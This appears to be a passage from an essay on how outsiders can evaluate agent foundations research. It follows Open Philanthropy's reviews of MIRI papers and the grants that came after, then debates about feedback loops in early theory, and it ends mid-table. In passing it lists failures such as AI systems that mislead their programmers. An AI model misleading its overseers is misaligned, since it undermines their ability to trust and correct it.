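A newcomer can use a proof checker to verify a proof, but she needs someone's judgement to know whether the theorem was worth proving. In 2016 Open Philanthropy collected twelve experts' judgements of MIRI's recent work. Their reviews are a good test of whether qualified outsiders could assess research in agent foundations. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director at the time, wrote down beforehand what he expected them to think.

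### How the review worked

Nick Beckstead led the investigation. MIRI picked five papers and results for it, all from highly reliable agent design, the core of the 2014 agenda. Four dealt with logical uncertainty and one with reflection, a system's reasoning about computations like its own. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff because it wanted to know what another hire would add. Older papers might also have involved Paul Christiano, one of the advisers judging the work.

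Four technical advisers, Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, divided up four of the papers so that two advisers read each one. Outside academics also reviewed these papers. The fifth result, logical induction, got no outside review because MIRI had not written it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Christiano and Daniel Dewey heard about it in person and each wrote a review. Dewey spent 100 hours studying the agenda as a whole.

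The academics judged whether the arguments were sound, how new and difficult the results were, and whether they improved anyone's understanding of reasoning with limited computing power. Only the advisers had to judge whether the work would reduce the risks from AI. This division made sense because a specialist in online learning can find a flaw in a proof without having a view on superintelligence. To get comparable answers about difficulty, Open Philanthropy asked reviewers to estimate, for example, how many months a graduate student would need to make similar progress.

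### The verdict and the grant

Open Philanthropy reported that reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Its advisers thought that the output as a whole was about what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision, and that a supervised student would be substantially more productive. This is a harsh comparison for a team of researchers, although the five items were only a selection of MIRI's work.

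The advisers generally did not think that solving the problems in the 2014 agenda would be crucial for reducing AI risk. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within twenty years. Some advisers thought that versions of the research could be valuable if done well. Open Philanthropy called its overall judgement of the agenda's potential "particularly tentative".

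Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $500,000 to MIRI, with a strong chance of renewal after a year. It decided against $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. Several of its reasons for recommending the grant had little to do with the papers. MIRI had helped bring the alignment problem to wider attention, might attract more technical people to it, and had given a lot of staff time to the review.

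Open Philanthropy also had doubts about its own verdict, partly because so few people were qualified to give one. Christiano, who had thought about these topics longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic. A student who knew only the size of the grant would have learned very little about what experts thought of the theorems.

### What Soares expected

Before the outside reviews began, Beckstead asked Soares how likely reviewers were to find each paper good, bad or "meh". Soares published his answers in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016) and warned that he hadn't thought hard about the numbers. The table compares his answers with the outside reviewers' conclusions, which for the three finished papers come from Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research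 Agenda* (2016).

| Paper | Bad | "Meh" | Good | What reviewers concluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (theorem provers) | 25% | 65% | 10% | The only outside reviewer praised it highly |
| *Optimal Predictors* (unfinished draft) | 40% | 35% | 25% | "Very mixed"; Open Philanthropy did not publish the reviews |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | One did not find the results particularly interesting; the other was "not extremely impressed" |
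| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | 35% | 57% | 8% | One found gaps in the proofs; the other thought it added very little |

Soares was right that the reviews would be mostly unenthusiastic. Based on his probabilities, the expected number of good reviews among the five outside reviews that Open Philanthropy published was 0.1 + 2 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.08, or about 0.7, and there was one. If the reviews were independent, his probabilities gave about a 50% chance of at least one good review.

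He also predicted some of the reasons. He expected specialists to complain that the online-learning paper ignored standard simplifications, and they did. He expected the advisers to be unsure why MIRI cared so much about logical uncertainty. Two advisers reviewed the finished papers on that topic and let Open Philanthropy publish their reviews, and both were unsure.

### The paper that did better than expected

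Soares gave the theorem-prover paper a 10% chance of a good outside review. He thought most reviewers would not understand it and a few would assume Gödel's theorems made its aim impossible.

In the paper, Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar considered a program that installs a new version of itself only after checking a proof that the new version is acceptable. The new version should be able to do the same with its own successor. The Löbian obstacle from the 2014 agenda stops a program from assuming that its own proof system is reliable, so Fallenstein and Kumar instead used increasingly strong assumptions that very large infinite sets exist. A program that assumes n + 1 of these sets can trust what a successor proves by assuming n of them. A program that starts with ten can therefore approve a successor with nine, which can approve one with eight. They built this into HOL, a logic that existing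 proof-checking software uses.

The outside reviewer understood the result, called it "an important milestone" and found the paper exceptionally well written. The reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. The reviewer also pointed out that nobody had tried the method on an actual self-updating program, and that Fallenstein and Kumar did not seem to have built a checker that could run inside HOL. Soares agreed, and reported that the follow-up project was going slowly.

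This paper was easier to judge because it belonged to an established subfield. The reviewer could compare it with several earlier projects, and it came with working software. But the advisers, who had to consider safety, were much less enthusiastic. One thought it looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, yet rated it less promising than usual as safety research. That adviser expected future AI systems to rely on heuristics and use logic where it helped, rather than reason mainly by proving theorems. If the student had taken technical praise as a sign of importance, she would have misjudged this adviser's view.

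### The gaps in the proof

Soares wrote that he would be "quite surprised" if anyone said the online-learning result was incorrect. An outside reviewer replied that the proofs had several problems and that their validity "cannot be established", though considerable effort could probably fix the problems.

The paper's algorithm compares forecasters on a sparse selection of their predictions, and the central proof bounds the chance that a forecaster looks good by luck. The reviewer's first objection was that two quantities in this proof depended on the selection's final length. That length could depend on future results, so knowing the quantities might give information about those results, which the proof assumed was impossible.

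Another step used a limit that holds for a fixed number as if it also held for a random one. With a die, for example, the chance of rolling at least 5 is one in three, but the chance of rolling at least whatever number comes up is 1. The reviewer suggested proving the limit for each fixed time first. The reviewer also noticed that the proof assumed, without showing it, that a sequence was a Markov chain, in which the next step depends only on the current one.

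Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax". His co-author Jessica Taylor published errata confirming that the disputed quantities depended only on past observations and that the sequence was a Markov chain. They added these clarifications to the paper. Soares's reply did not discuss the random number.

The same reviewer also objected more broadly that the paper introduced its own confusing notation although a framework for delayed feedback already existed, and that it missed some relevant results. The reviewer found it close to self-defeating to use unlimited computing power to study a problem that exists only because computing power is limited. Soares accepted the point about notation and explained that MIRI's researchers "aren't natives to this subfield". His general answer about computing power was that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms. He considered even an extremely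 slow algorithm progress, because existing theories of ideal prediction could not run on any computer.

The reviewer mistakenly objected that the paper neither used the standard method of giving more weight to forecasters that have done well nor explained why that method would not work. Soares pointed out that the paper's third section gives an example designed to show why it fails. So an expert who read the proofs closely enough to find real gaps still missed part of the argument for the paper's approach.

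The two outside reviewers also disagreed about how hard the work was. One thought any competent graduate student with mathematical maturity could derive the main results in a day or two. The other estimated a couple of weeks for a junior professor or postdoc with the right background, and a month or two to write up a correct argument. If the student had received both estimates for her own paper, she would not have known whether it represented days or months of work. The objections to particular lines of the proof would have been much more useful to her, because she could have checked them herself.

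### MIRI's explanations for the poor reviews

MIRI had warned Open Philanthropy that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. MIRI thought this was probably true whether or not it had made substantial progress. If so, a bad review is only weak evidence against the research.

For example, suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a line of research is making progress. Suppose also that reviewers like 20% of papers from research that is making progress and 10% of papers from research that isn't. A bad review lowers the chance of progress only to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.9), or 47%, while a good review raises it to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1), or 67%. These numbers are invented, but MIRI's warning similarly makes a bad review weak evidence, so any explanation of why experts would be unimpressed needs to be tested in some other way.

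One of MIRI's explanations was that it chose problems based on mathematical intuitions that were hard to convey. If that is right, people who spend longer talking to MIRI's researchers should come to agree with them more. Christiano's optimism fits this, but Dewey remained unconvinced after 100 hours of study. Neither case is strong evidence, because people who already find the intuitions appealing are more likely to spend years on the subject.

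Soares hoped that outsiders could judge the intuitions more objectively once MIRI had a record of solving, or failing to solve, the problems it chose. That is a fair test, and repeated failure would count against the intuitions. But the test takes years, and outsiders could not see the whole record after MIRI began keeping most of its results private in 2018.

Soares's second explanation was that *Inductive Coherence* and the online-learning paper mattered mainly together, because the obvious ways of achieving their two goals were incompatible. In predictions he made before seeing the reviews, he had counted the two papers as a single result and given a 70% chance that Christiano would think they added up to real progress on logical uncertainty. One adviser, who had read MIRI's blog post as well as *Inductive Coherence*, agreed that the conflict between the two goals was perhaps more interesting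 than the paper itself.

This explanation could easily have looked much weaker if researchers had found no way to combine the two goals, or had found one that owed nothing to either paper. But by the time the reviews came out, MIRI had developed logical induction, and according to MIRI (2016), the two papers "led directly" to it. One outside reviewer of the online-learning paper had predicted that its methods and results would not lead to significant future work. That prediction soon proved wrong, if logical induction counts as significant.

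Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a more general reason, also before the reviews. He expected the techniques that eventually make AI safe to have very simple cores that take about three paragraphs to explain. A reviewer who had not spent years on the problem would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." In his view, when one of MIRI's solutions looks difficult, it shows that the researchers are still "flailing around".

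People often find a solution obvious once they have seen it, and this is true of trivial results as well as hard ones, so a reviewer who calls a result easy provides no evidence for Yudkowsky's view. To test whether a result was easy, you can give competent people the problem without the answer. Open Philanthropy could have done this with the online-learning paper by asking a few graduate students to try for a week. If most of them had succeeded, that would have shown the result was easy. Another sign is whether other people use the idea. Yudkowsky's own example was Judea Pearl's causal models, which have a simple central idea and which many researchers in other fields have adopted.

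MIRI also considered a more ordinary explanation, that its exposition was weak. Reviewers complained about the writing in the online-learning paper, but not much about the writing in the other papers. An adviser thought *Inductive Coherence* was significantly better written than most papers they reviewed for conferences. However, the papers didn't explain why anyone worried about AI should care about the results.

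### What the reviewers understood

Open Philanthropy asked its advisers how MIRI thought each paper related to the risks from AI. The adviser on *Inductive Coherence* found no answer in the paper, which does not mention safety, and no direct answer in MIRI's blog post. The adviser on the online-learning paper was "not entirely sure" what MIRI had in mind and offered several guesses.

Soares more or less agreed with some of the guesses, but said they missed the main reason he cared about these problems. He described all of AI as one mathematical task. Let f(a) be how good the universe would be if the system took action a. The system has to find an action that makes f(a) large. It cannot calculate f exactly, so it needs a way to estimate the results of calculations it has not done, which is the problem of logical uncertainty. It also needs the right definition of "if the system took action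 a", which is a problem in decision theory. Soares was worried because nobody knew how to solve either problem properly, even in principle.

This takes one paragraph to explain and makes the connection between the problems much clearer, but Soares published it after the experts had finished, in his reply to their reviews. The papers lacked an explanation of how a solution would help, which is one of the tests of a legible problem, so a student who read them would have had to guess, as the experts did.

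The theorem-prover paper is a better example of outsiders who understood the reasons and rejected them. Both advisers explained MIRI's concern about programs that have to trust their successors, and Soares largely accepted one of the descriptions, though he would have changed the emphasis. Both advisers still thought the problem was unlikely to matter in practice. One doubted that people would be able to prove strong claims about advanced AI systems, and Soares agreed with most of that.

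He suspected they really disagreed about two things outside the paper. He thought it was much harder to align a very capable system without understanding how it reasons, and he was more optimistic that basic research could change what kind of AI people built first. Better mathematics in the paper would not have settled either question.

The adviser on *Inductive Coherence* gave double Q-learning as an example of the kind of research they preferred. Q-learning, a popular method for training AI agents, tends to overestimate how good the agent's situation is. Double Q-learning is a version that corrects this, and it also improved the performance of modern systems. Soares thought this was good work, but expected ordinary machine-learning researchers to do it without MIRI's help.

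### Dewey's case against the misunderstanding theory

In 2017 Dewey, who by then led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, gave a fuller account of his views in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (Dewey, 2017). He agreed with MIRI that existing theories such as AIXI were unsatisfactory, and with most of its reasons for thinking so. He also agreed that some mistakes in designing an advanced AI system would be catastrophic, but he doubted whether MIRI's theory would help prevent them.

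Part of his evidence was that few AI researchers supported the work. His argument has six steps:

1. If MIRI's theory were good basic science of AI, or applied to systems like today's, a reasonable number of outside AI researchers should recognise this.
2. Few of them do, including people who have thought carefully about the risks.
3. Some of the lack of interest must come from poor communication and from MIRI's position outside academia.
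4. But the reviewers' descriptions of the papers seemed accurate and thoughtful, and some reviewers admired the theorem-prover paper. If they had mainly been reacting to MIRI's style, their reviews would have been less accurate and more dismissive.
5. Academics did take up other topics that MIRI had proposed, including corrigibility and value learning. Researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley were publishing on them, and its founder Stuart Russell had made the alignment of AI with human values a central theme of his work.
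6. The lack of interest is therefore evidence that highly reliable agent design is less promising.

The fourth step is only partly right. The reviewers described the theorems well, but two of the advisers did not know why MIRI was trying to prove them. Dewey's long conversations with the advisers gave him better evidence and made him fairly confident that their views came from technical knowledge and research taste, but outsiders have to take his word for that.

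The fifth step is a good comparison because MIRI had the same reputation and unusual writing style in all of these areas. If reputation and style had been the whole problem, academics should have ignored corrigibility too. But the topics also differed in how easy they were to work on. The 2015 paper on shutdown gave five conditions that anyone could test a proposal against. Readers of the papers on logical uncertainty had to accept a new definition without being told what it was for. Academics may have preferred corrigibility because it was more important or because MIRI had stated it more clearly, and we can't tell which from Dewey's comparison.

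### Philosophers and decision theory

Dewey gave a counterexample to his own argument. He was "pretty sure" that MIRI's work on decision theory was a very significant step forward for philosophy, even though few professional philosophers supported it. He blamed their lack of support on social dynamics and poor communication.

He treated the two cases differently because he knew a very small number of philosophers who had seriously evaluated the decision theory and thought highly of it, and he had seen no good objections to it. He knew of no comparable group of AI researchers who thought highly of the rest of the work on highly reliable agent design. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on a handful of people. It also suggests that he could change his mind if a few respected AI researchers studied the rest of the work closely and admired it.

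### From 25% to 10%

Dewey also had doubts about the theory itself. He could find no case where anyone had used a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning to fix or prevent a problem in a real AI system, even though researchers had known about Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI for years. He thought that if MIRI's approach were going to work on advanced systems, some early results should already be useful for current ones. He put the chance that the theory would apply at perhaps 25%.

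After also accounting for the lack of supporters, he estimated about a 20% chance that a mature version of the theory would significantly help researchers build aligned AI if they had done little other alignment research.

But Dewey was about 75% confident that other alignment research was more promising than MIRI's. He was most hopeful about training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, an idea he took largely from Christiano. A very harmful decision would then have to come from a series of steps that people had each endorsed. If this approach worked, there would be less need for MIRI's theory, so he lowered his estimate to around 10%.

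He did not think a 10% chance made the research a bad investment. Few other funders or researchers were likely to support it, and he was "excited to support at least some" of it. He respected MIRI's researchers, and some of them were much more optimistic than he was, so he thought the chance that they were closer to the truth was higher than 1%. He thought MIRI was about the right size to find out whether its researchers were correct.

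### Soares's reply

Soares called Dewey's summary of MIRI's reasoning decent, but changed one premise. Dewey had written that even minor mistakes were likely to cause catastrophic misalignment. Soares thought many mistakes that seem small early in the design process would make a system extremely difficult to align later.

He compared them to a decision in the early 1970s by the designers of the programming language C to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length. The choice looked minor, but programs that handle the character wrongly have caused security problems ever since. He added that an AI system with a serious flaw would most likely not work, but that its developers might instead see that it was misaligned and not know how to fix it in time.

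On the lack of precedents, Soares argued that AIXI was a poor example because it combined ideas researchers were already using. He thought the work of Thomas Bayes, Alan Turing, Claude Shannon and Pearl better showed how basic theory helps engineers. Probability theory, for instance, helps people understand why a machine-learning method works, and he expected a theory of logical uncertainty to be useful in the same way. This is a serious answer, but probability theory was well established before anyone applied it to machine learning, so its usefulness there cannot show which unfinished theories will turn out to be as useful. Soares did not respond directly to Dewey's argument about the lack of supporters.

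Dewey then asked for one or two examples of failures that the research would help prevent. Dewey was confused because Soares had said that MIRI often focused on failures that were easy to foresee, but also that no particular failure motivated its work on logical uncertainty. A further reply from MIRI's side listed some failures, such as systems that mislead their programmers. It said that there was usually no simple link between one open problem and one failure, and that better understanding should help with many failures at once.

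This exchange shows how hard it was to learn MIRI's reasons. Dewey had worked on the question for more than 100 hours, with direct access to the researchers, and still did not know how the problems were supposed to relate to the dangers. He said in the comments that he found Christiano's reasons much easier to understand. Another commenter, who had followed MIRI since 2011, had the same experience.

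A third objected that Christiano's approach might look better only because fewer people had criticised it. Christiano agreed with the basic point but replied that his approach was also much easier to criticise, since he was already writing code for it. A student choosing between the two programmes likewise could not assume that the one that was easier to understand was better, but she could find out sooner if it was wrong.

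### One good review and a larger grant

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a second grant, of $3.75 million over three years. The annual amount, $1.25 million, was two and a half times the first grant. Open Philanthropy had planned to wait two years before reassessing MIRI in depth. It explains the change on its grant page, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*.

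The main new evidence was a very positive review of logical induction by an outside machine-learning researcher. The researcher was interested in AI safety, had an outstanding reputation in the field of machine learning, and had impressed at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

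Dewey's comparison with philosophy had lacked this kind of evidence. Here, as in the earlier calculation, one favourable opinion can reasonably count for more than several lukewarm ones, but that depends on how many people a funder asks. If each expert has a 10% chance of liking unproductive research, a funder who asks ten of them has about a 65% chance of finding at least one who likes it. Open Philanthropy published neither the review nor the reviewer's name, so outsiders could not see what the reviewer admired or check the reasons.

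On balance, the advisers' opinions and arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of the value of MIRI's research. It had become more confident only that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable, given how different it was from other safety research. Open Philanthropy had also made several other AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant would look like a special endorsement of MIRI.

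According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), Open Philanthropy wanted to provide about half of MIRI's budget. The increase came with a condition unrelated to theorems, which was that MIRI raise the other half elsewhere.

Two years later Open Philanthropy recommended another $2.65 million to supplement the 2017 grant, and it saw the basic arguments for and against supporting MIRI much as before. MIRI's funding had therefore grown several times over while most of the experts' doubts remained. A newcomer could not judge the research by the grants, and she could not read the one review that had done most to increase them.

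## Whether early theory should be held to clear problems and quick feedback

Dewey doubted MIRI's theory partly because so few AI researchers supported it. Some people in the field would answer that outsiders were asking for the wrong things, because nobody can state a problem clearly without the right concepts. If they are right, newcomers should not expect precise statements and fast feedback from a subject this young; otherwise, the shortage of clear problems is a fault that researchers could fix.

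### Making the field more like a normal one

In 2023 Nora Ammann, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and Matt MacDermott published a dialogue about how to strengthen agent foundations. They took the field's value for granted and used its name for any conceptual or formal work on agency, not just MIRI's kind. MacDermott asked whether the field should keep its unusual form or become more like an ordinary academic subject. He thought a useful mathematical theory of agency was probably within reach, mainly because few people had spent much time looking for one, though this argument weakens the longer people look without finding it.

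MacDermott proposed a programme called "Reverse MATS". MATS pairs newcomers with experienced alignment researchers. Reverse MATS would send a newcomer who had read a lot about alignment to assist an established academic in a field such as information theory, and the two would look for a connection between their subjects. The newcomer could catch mistakes well known in alignment, such as assuming that a system will want whatever its training rewarded, and in return would work beside an expert every day. But MacDermott knew of no good introduction that would persuade such an academic that basic research on agency could reduce the risks from AI.

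Gietelink Oldenziel said that ideas, not money, persuade academics. They have to believe that a problem is tractable and interesting, and that their own methods might solve it. This is close to asking for well-posed problems. Yet he also thought that much scientific progress comes from "pockets of deep expertise", small groups whose work outsiders can't follow for years. Such a group may have solved three parts of a problem and still have nothing to show because the fourth is missing. He warned that many people who claim this kind of expertise are frauds or wrong. He conservatively estimated that 90–95% of academic research in science and technology is "predictably irrelevant" or bad in some other way.

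His answer was to bet on many different groups, as a venture capitalist would. That works for a funder, who can be wrong about most of them and still succeed, but a student has only one career. From outside, she can't easily tell a group with real expertise from one that is fooling itself. Partial results are the best evidence she could ask for, since a group that has solved three parts of a problem can publish those three solutions.

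Ammann wanted many methods but a narrow set of guiding questions. She had seen people become so absorbed in the puzzles of agency that they stopped connecting their work to AI risk. She also wanted close contact with applied work, such as research on what happens inside trained models.

### Kwa's list and the case for open-ended work

Thomas Kwa, an alignment researcher, was disappointed that the three participants in the dialogue had discussed mentoring, grants and how research works in general, but not the technical problems. Kwa argued that any attempt to build a field depends on whether its problems are important and tractable. In his view, researchers with different viewpoints first develop a sense of which problems matter, then try many approaches until one solves several of the problems and so becomes established. He thought it needlessly helpless to recruit people just so they could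 start completely new agendas that nobody else understood.

He would have started by listing the most important problems as specifically as possible, and he gave three examples:

- **Goals with limited scope.** People have these all the time. Someone who wants a cup of tea doesn't devote her life to making sure that she gets one. Kwa could not state exactly what a solution should satisfy, but thought it might help with corrigibility or with measuring an agent's impact.
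- **A better model of an agent.** It should have the good properties of logical induction and several others as well.
- **Agents with incomplete preferences.** How corrigible and how capable can they be?

An agent has incomplete preferences if, for some options A and B, it prefers neither and a small improvement to A doesn't change that. If the agent thought A and B equally good, adding a dollar to A would make it choose A. Thornley and his colleagues tried to train agents whose preferences between shorter and longer runs are incomplete in this way, so the third problem has already led to an experiment.

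Kwa admitted that the first problem is not well-posed. He asked researchers only to be as specific as they can, which is a weaker demand than an agreed success condition. That specificity would still help a student, because she would know which part of the problem was missing. One of the dialogue's participants replied that he agreed with Kwa.

Another commenter, apparently the LessWrong user aysja, wanted more people to puzzle about agency and fewer to work backwards from a goal in alignment, because nobody yet knows which concepts are the right ones. If everyone starts from the same list of problems, they may all make the same mistake and miss surprising facts about agency that the list excludes. The commenter pointed out that Claude Shannon, Charles Darwin and Michael Faraday began with open-ended exploration and built their theories later. The commenter would welcome clear problems once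 the field had more of a foundation, but thought that until then they risked producing the irrelevant work that Gietelink Oldenziel had complained about.

Kwa and the other commenter both want clear problems eventually, but they disagree about what should come first. Kwa expects people to develop good concepts as they try to solve problems, while the other commenter expects that people who first improve their concepts will then find good problems to work on.

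A third commenter described how to combine the two, using the example of a climate scientist. She may choose a topic because the answer could help reduce climate change, and she should occasionally check that it still could, but on most days she just tries to understand the climate. This seems sensible, although it assumes that she is able to check. She can ask other climate scientists, and they have a shared theory to consult.

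### "What are your feedback loops?"

A reader of Altair's *My research agenda in agent foundations* asked him what his feedback loops were. The reader was apparently Raymond Arnold, who works on the LessWrong site and posts there as Raemon. He felt agent foundations was important but worried about how anyone could tell if they were making real progress. He accepted that results might take a few years, but wondered whether feedback could come sooner.

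The reply, apparently also from aysja, was that good research depends on taste, which is very hard to get feedback on. If you could easily explain why an idea looked promising, other people would probably have thought of it already. Einstein suspected at 16 that there was something strange about light, and needed about ten more years to turn that suspicion into a theory. Pressure to be fast and easy to follow could lead people to do science "under the streetlight", working on what is easy to study instead of where the answers are likely to be.

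Arnold had proposed a way to train this kind of judgement. *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* describes a programme for noticing which ways of thinking work and getting better at them. He had tested it for a couple of weeks. People would start with physics puzzles, take as long as they liked, and aim to get 95% right while inventing better ways to think. One reader objected that the hard part of early science is finding the right question, which somebody has already done for such puzzles. Arnold agreed that the puzzles were inadequate and said he would probably give up if he had nothing much better after six months.

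The same reader gave a more general reason for doubt. A feedback loop needs a goal, a way to check how far you are from it, and a way to change course. An engineer has all three, but someone founding a science doesn't yet know what she is aiming for. If people demand a goal anyway, she may drop the subject or replace the question that confuses her with the closest concept that already has a formula.

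An early definition can miss part of the idea it stands for, as the formal stand-in for manipulation did in the 2015 shutdown paper. But because that definition was exact, the researchers could find a case it missed and publish it alongside the theorem. If they had left the idea vague, they might have gone on believing they had dealt with manipulation. An early definition does more harm when people stop looking for counterexamples to it.

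Arnold worried that without better feedback, some people drift into machine-learning experiments because they can quickly show that they are doing something real, while others pick a direction, explore it for years and hope that they turn out to have good taste. In a comment in *All of Raemon's Comments + Replies*, he placed himself generally in MIRI's camp, which thinks most experimental work on alignment is confused. But he found it reasonable to conclude that theoretical progress looked even more confused, and to look for a way to get feedback from experiments.

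His worry applies most of all to newcomers, who have no record yet to show whether their taste is good.

### Neither mathematics nor science

Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*, explains why people find his work hard to place. Scientists look for a theory that explains something they have observed, then test its predictions. Mathematicians derive theorems from axioms, which don't have to describe anything real. Altair wants to understand agents, which are real, but he works almost entirely by thinking and proving theorems. He is also not yet sure which mathematical objects he should prove theorems about.

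People often ask him what experiments he plans. To him this is like asking why he hasn't soldered a prototype. Powerful agents don't exist yet, building one to see what happens would be far too dangerous, and current AI models don't display what he wants to understand. He also believes he already has enough information, since everyone has spent a lifetime around agents and engineers know the mathematics that AI systems run on. He thinks we don't yet understand what we already know. He follows the example of the theory of computation, which people developed without experiments.

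In the longest objection, a critic whose account is now anonymous pointed out that Altair does have agents to study. People are agents some of the time, and anyone can cheaply run experiments on language models. The critic asked why a theory of agency that explains neither should be expected to describe the first dangerous AI system, which will probably be messy too. The critic also thought the theory of computation might be a lucky exception, since many ideas make intuitive sense but very few have turned out to have a simple mathematical core.

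Nate Showell compared the field to string theory, whose subject matter is also mostly out of reach of experiments. Altair replied that he wanted to know what agency is, not to build a theory of idealised superintelligences, and that his theory should eventually make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. He told the anonymous critic that he constantly worried about whether his assumptions matched reality, and that he would look for ways to apply a theory as soon as he had one that made strong claims. He said he did not have one yet and would not be surprised if it took a few more years.

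This answers the charge that he doesn't care about reality, but it also means he had nothing yet that an experiment could refute. Although that may be normal for early theory, it leaves his readers with no way to tell slow progress from no progress.

Cole Wyeth gave an example of a prediction that researchers could already test. Solomonoff's ideal predictor, from the 2014 agenda, predicts data as if a randomly chosen program had produced them. Wyeth suspected that language models approximate this predictor when they pick up a pattern from their prompt. He therefore predicted that they would do reasonably well at continuing the output of random programs without any extra training, and they apparently did. Wyeth calls the connection very loose, and a model might succeed for other reasons, but the test could have shown that his prediction was wrong.

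Mateusz Bagiński was persuaded that theory alone might be enough, but not that it would be. He thought a theory of agents might resemble the theory of computation, or it might resemble the study of complex systems, where surprising observations often come before the theory. His example was Kleiber's law, under which an animal's energy use is proportional to the ¾ power of its weight. An animal 10,000 times as heavy as another uses only about 1,000 times as much energy. Biologists found the pattern by measuring animals, and without those measurements no one would have known to look for a derivation. Geoffrey West and his colleagues later derived it from the shape of the networks, such as blood vessels, that supply the body.

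Bagiński's position is the most defensible. Altair may be right that he needs no experiments, but he can't know this before he has the theory. If agents turn out to be like animal metabolism, researchers who made no observations will have missed the pattern they needed to explain.

### What the historical examples support

A list of great scientists who began with open-ended exploration can't show that exploring works better unless we also know how often each approach failed. Nobody has those figures, and most people who explore an open question and find nothing leave no trace in the history of science. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 people tried to found a field, 800 of them by exploring, and that ten became famous founders, eight of them explorers. Explorers would make up most of the famous founders, but only 1% of them would have succeeded, the same rate as everyone else.

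In the comments on *Agent foundations*, aysja accepted that there is a selection effect but replied that most experiments are forgotten too. aysja argued that the value of successes matters as well as their frequency, and that thinking from first principles has produced some of the most important concepts in science. The anonymous critic answered that a failed experiment is still useful because it shows someone that they should abandon an idea, whereas a failed exploration often gives no such signal. This matters a great deal to someone who has only a few years for the work.

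One defender of open-ended work asked what feedback could possibly have led Darwin to the idea that species change, which makes Darwin a good test. When he set out on the *Beagle* in 1831, he believed that species were permanent. On the way home in 1836, he noticed that mockingbirds differed between Galápagos islands, and wrote that such facts might undermine the belief in fixed species. Part of the answer is what he then learned from a specialist. Early in 1837 the ornithologist John Gould examined the specimens and concluded, unexpectedly for Darwin, that the mockingbirds belonged to three separate species. Darwin opened his first notebook on how species change that July.

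Darwin's case gives some support to exploration, because nobody had planned this test and he would not have found it sooner by demanding a clear problem in 1831. But he also had crates of specimens that could surprise him, and an expert who could classify them without knowing or caring what theory they might support. Agent foundations has few equivalents. The closest are puzzles such as the five-and-ten problem, in which a proof can surprise even the person who set up the example.

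Darwin's failures are less well known. In 1839 he argued that the "parallel roads" of Glen Roy, level terraces on Scottish hillsides, were old sea beaches. They were actually the shores of a lake dammed by a glacier, and he gave up his theory in the 1860s. He had been as curious and as careful an observer at Glen Roy as in the Galápagos.

Shannon and Faraday had even more to check their ideas against. Shannon developed information theory over about a decade, much of it at Bell Labs, the research arm of a telephone company. One of his results is that a line with a bandwidth of B hertz, whose signal is S times as powerful as the random noise on it, can reliably carry at most

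B × log₂(1 + S) bits per second.

For a telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a signal-to-noise ratio of 1,000, the limit is about 30,000 bits per second. Engineers could compare this figure with equipment that already worked. Faraday could move a magnet near a coil of wire and see at once whether a needle moved. Another defender of open-ended research conceded that Faraday was evidence against the view that quick checks and good taste tend to conflict.

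Adam Scholl thinks that most work that founded a field involved feedback from the world, but often of a kind that other scientists would not have recognised. He doubts that Darwin, Shannon or Sadi Carnot, who helped found the science of heat engines, would have described their work as depending on immediate feedback from present-day systems. He asked whether PIBBSS, a fellowship programme that brings researchers from other fields into AI safety, would admit people like them today. His claim about feedback fits Darwin's case well, but it offers a newcomer little reassurance, because she may also fail to recognise feedback that other scientists couldn't.

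Altair's own example was Alan Turing, who he believed had worked out the theory of computation so that people could build better computers. Two commenters doubted this. One recalled from a biography that Turing was trying to answer a question in pure mathematics, and Altair said he was not very confident of his version. The mathematician David Hilbert had asked for a mechanical procedure that could decide whether any statement follows from the rules of logic. Someone could have shown that such a procedure exists by producing one, but to prove that none exists, Turing first had to define "mechanical procedure". He did this in 1936 by analysing what a human clerk does when calculating with pencil and paper.

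The correction supports Kwa's side. Turing had a specific question and needed a new concept to answer it. He could check the concept without an experiment, because Alonzo Church had independently proposed a definition that looked completely different, and Turing showed that both cover the same calculations. Logical induction passed a similar check when its single criterion turned out to imply ten conditions that other people had proposed separately. A newcomer with her own definition can look for this kind of agreement, and AI provers may help her find it faster.

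### Four ideas of what the research is for

*Why Agent Foundations?* opens by imagining a newcomer who looks for an explanation of why anyone thinks these strange questions are unavoidable and finds only "bits and pieces". *agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science*, a reply to Altair's essay from November 2025, concludes from the essay's comments that people have not settled what the field is. In *empirical vs mathematical joints of nature*, a 2024 discussion with a colleague, Altair himself was unsure what a shared paradigm would mean for a subject more like mathematics than science.

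*Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) found that supporters also disagree about how the work would make AI safer. It separated four arguments that people had been mixing up.

| Argument | What the research has to provide | Who has argued for it | An objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some insight that is useful for safety | Wei Dai, about decision theory | The same insight might help people build more powerful AI |
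| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts, with or without an exact theory | Yudkowsky, Soares, Demski and Bensinger | Other research also reduces confusion, and an inexact theory may not be enough |
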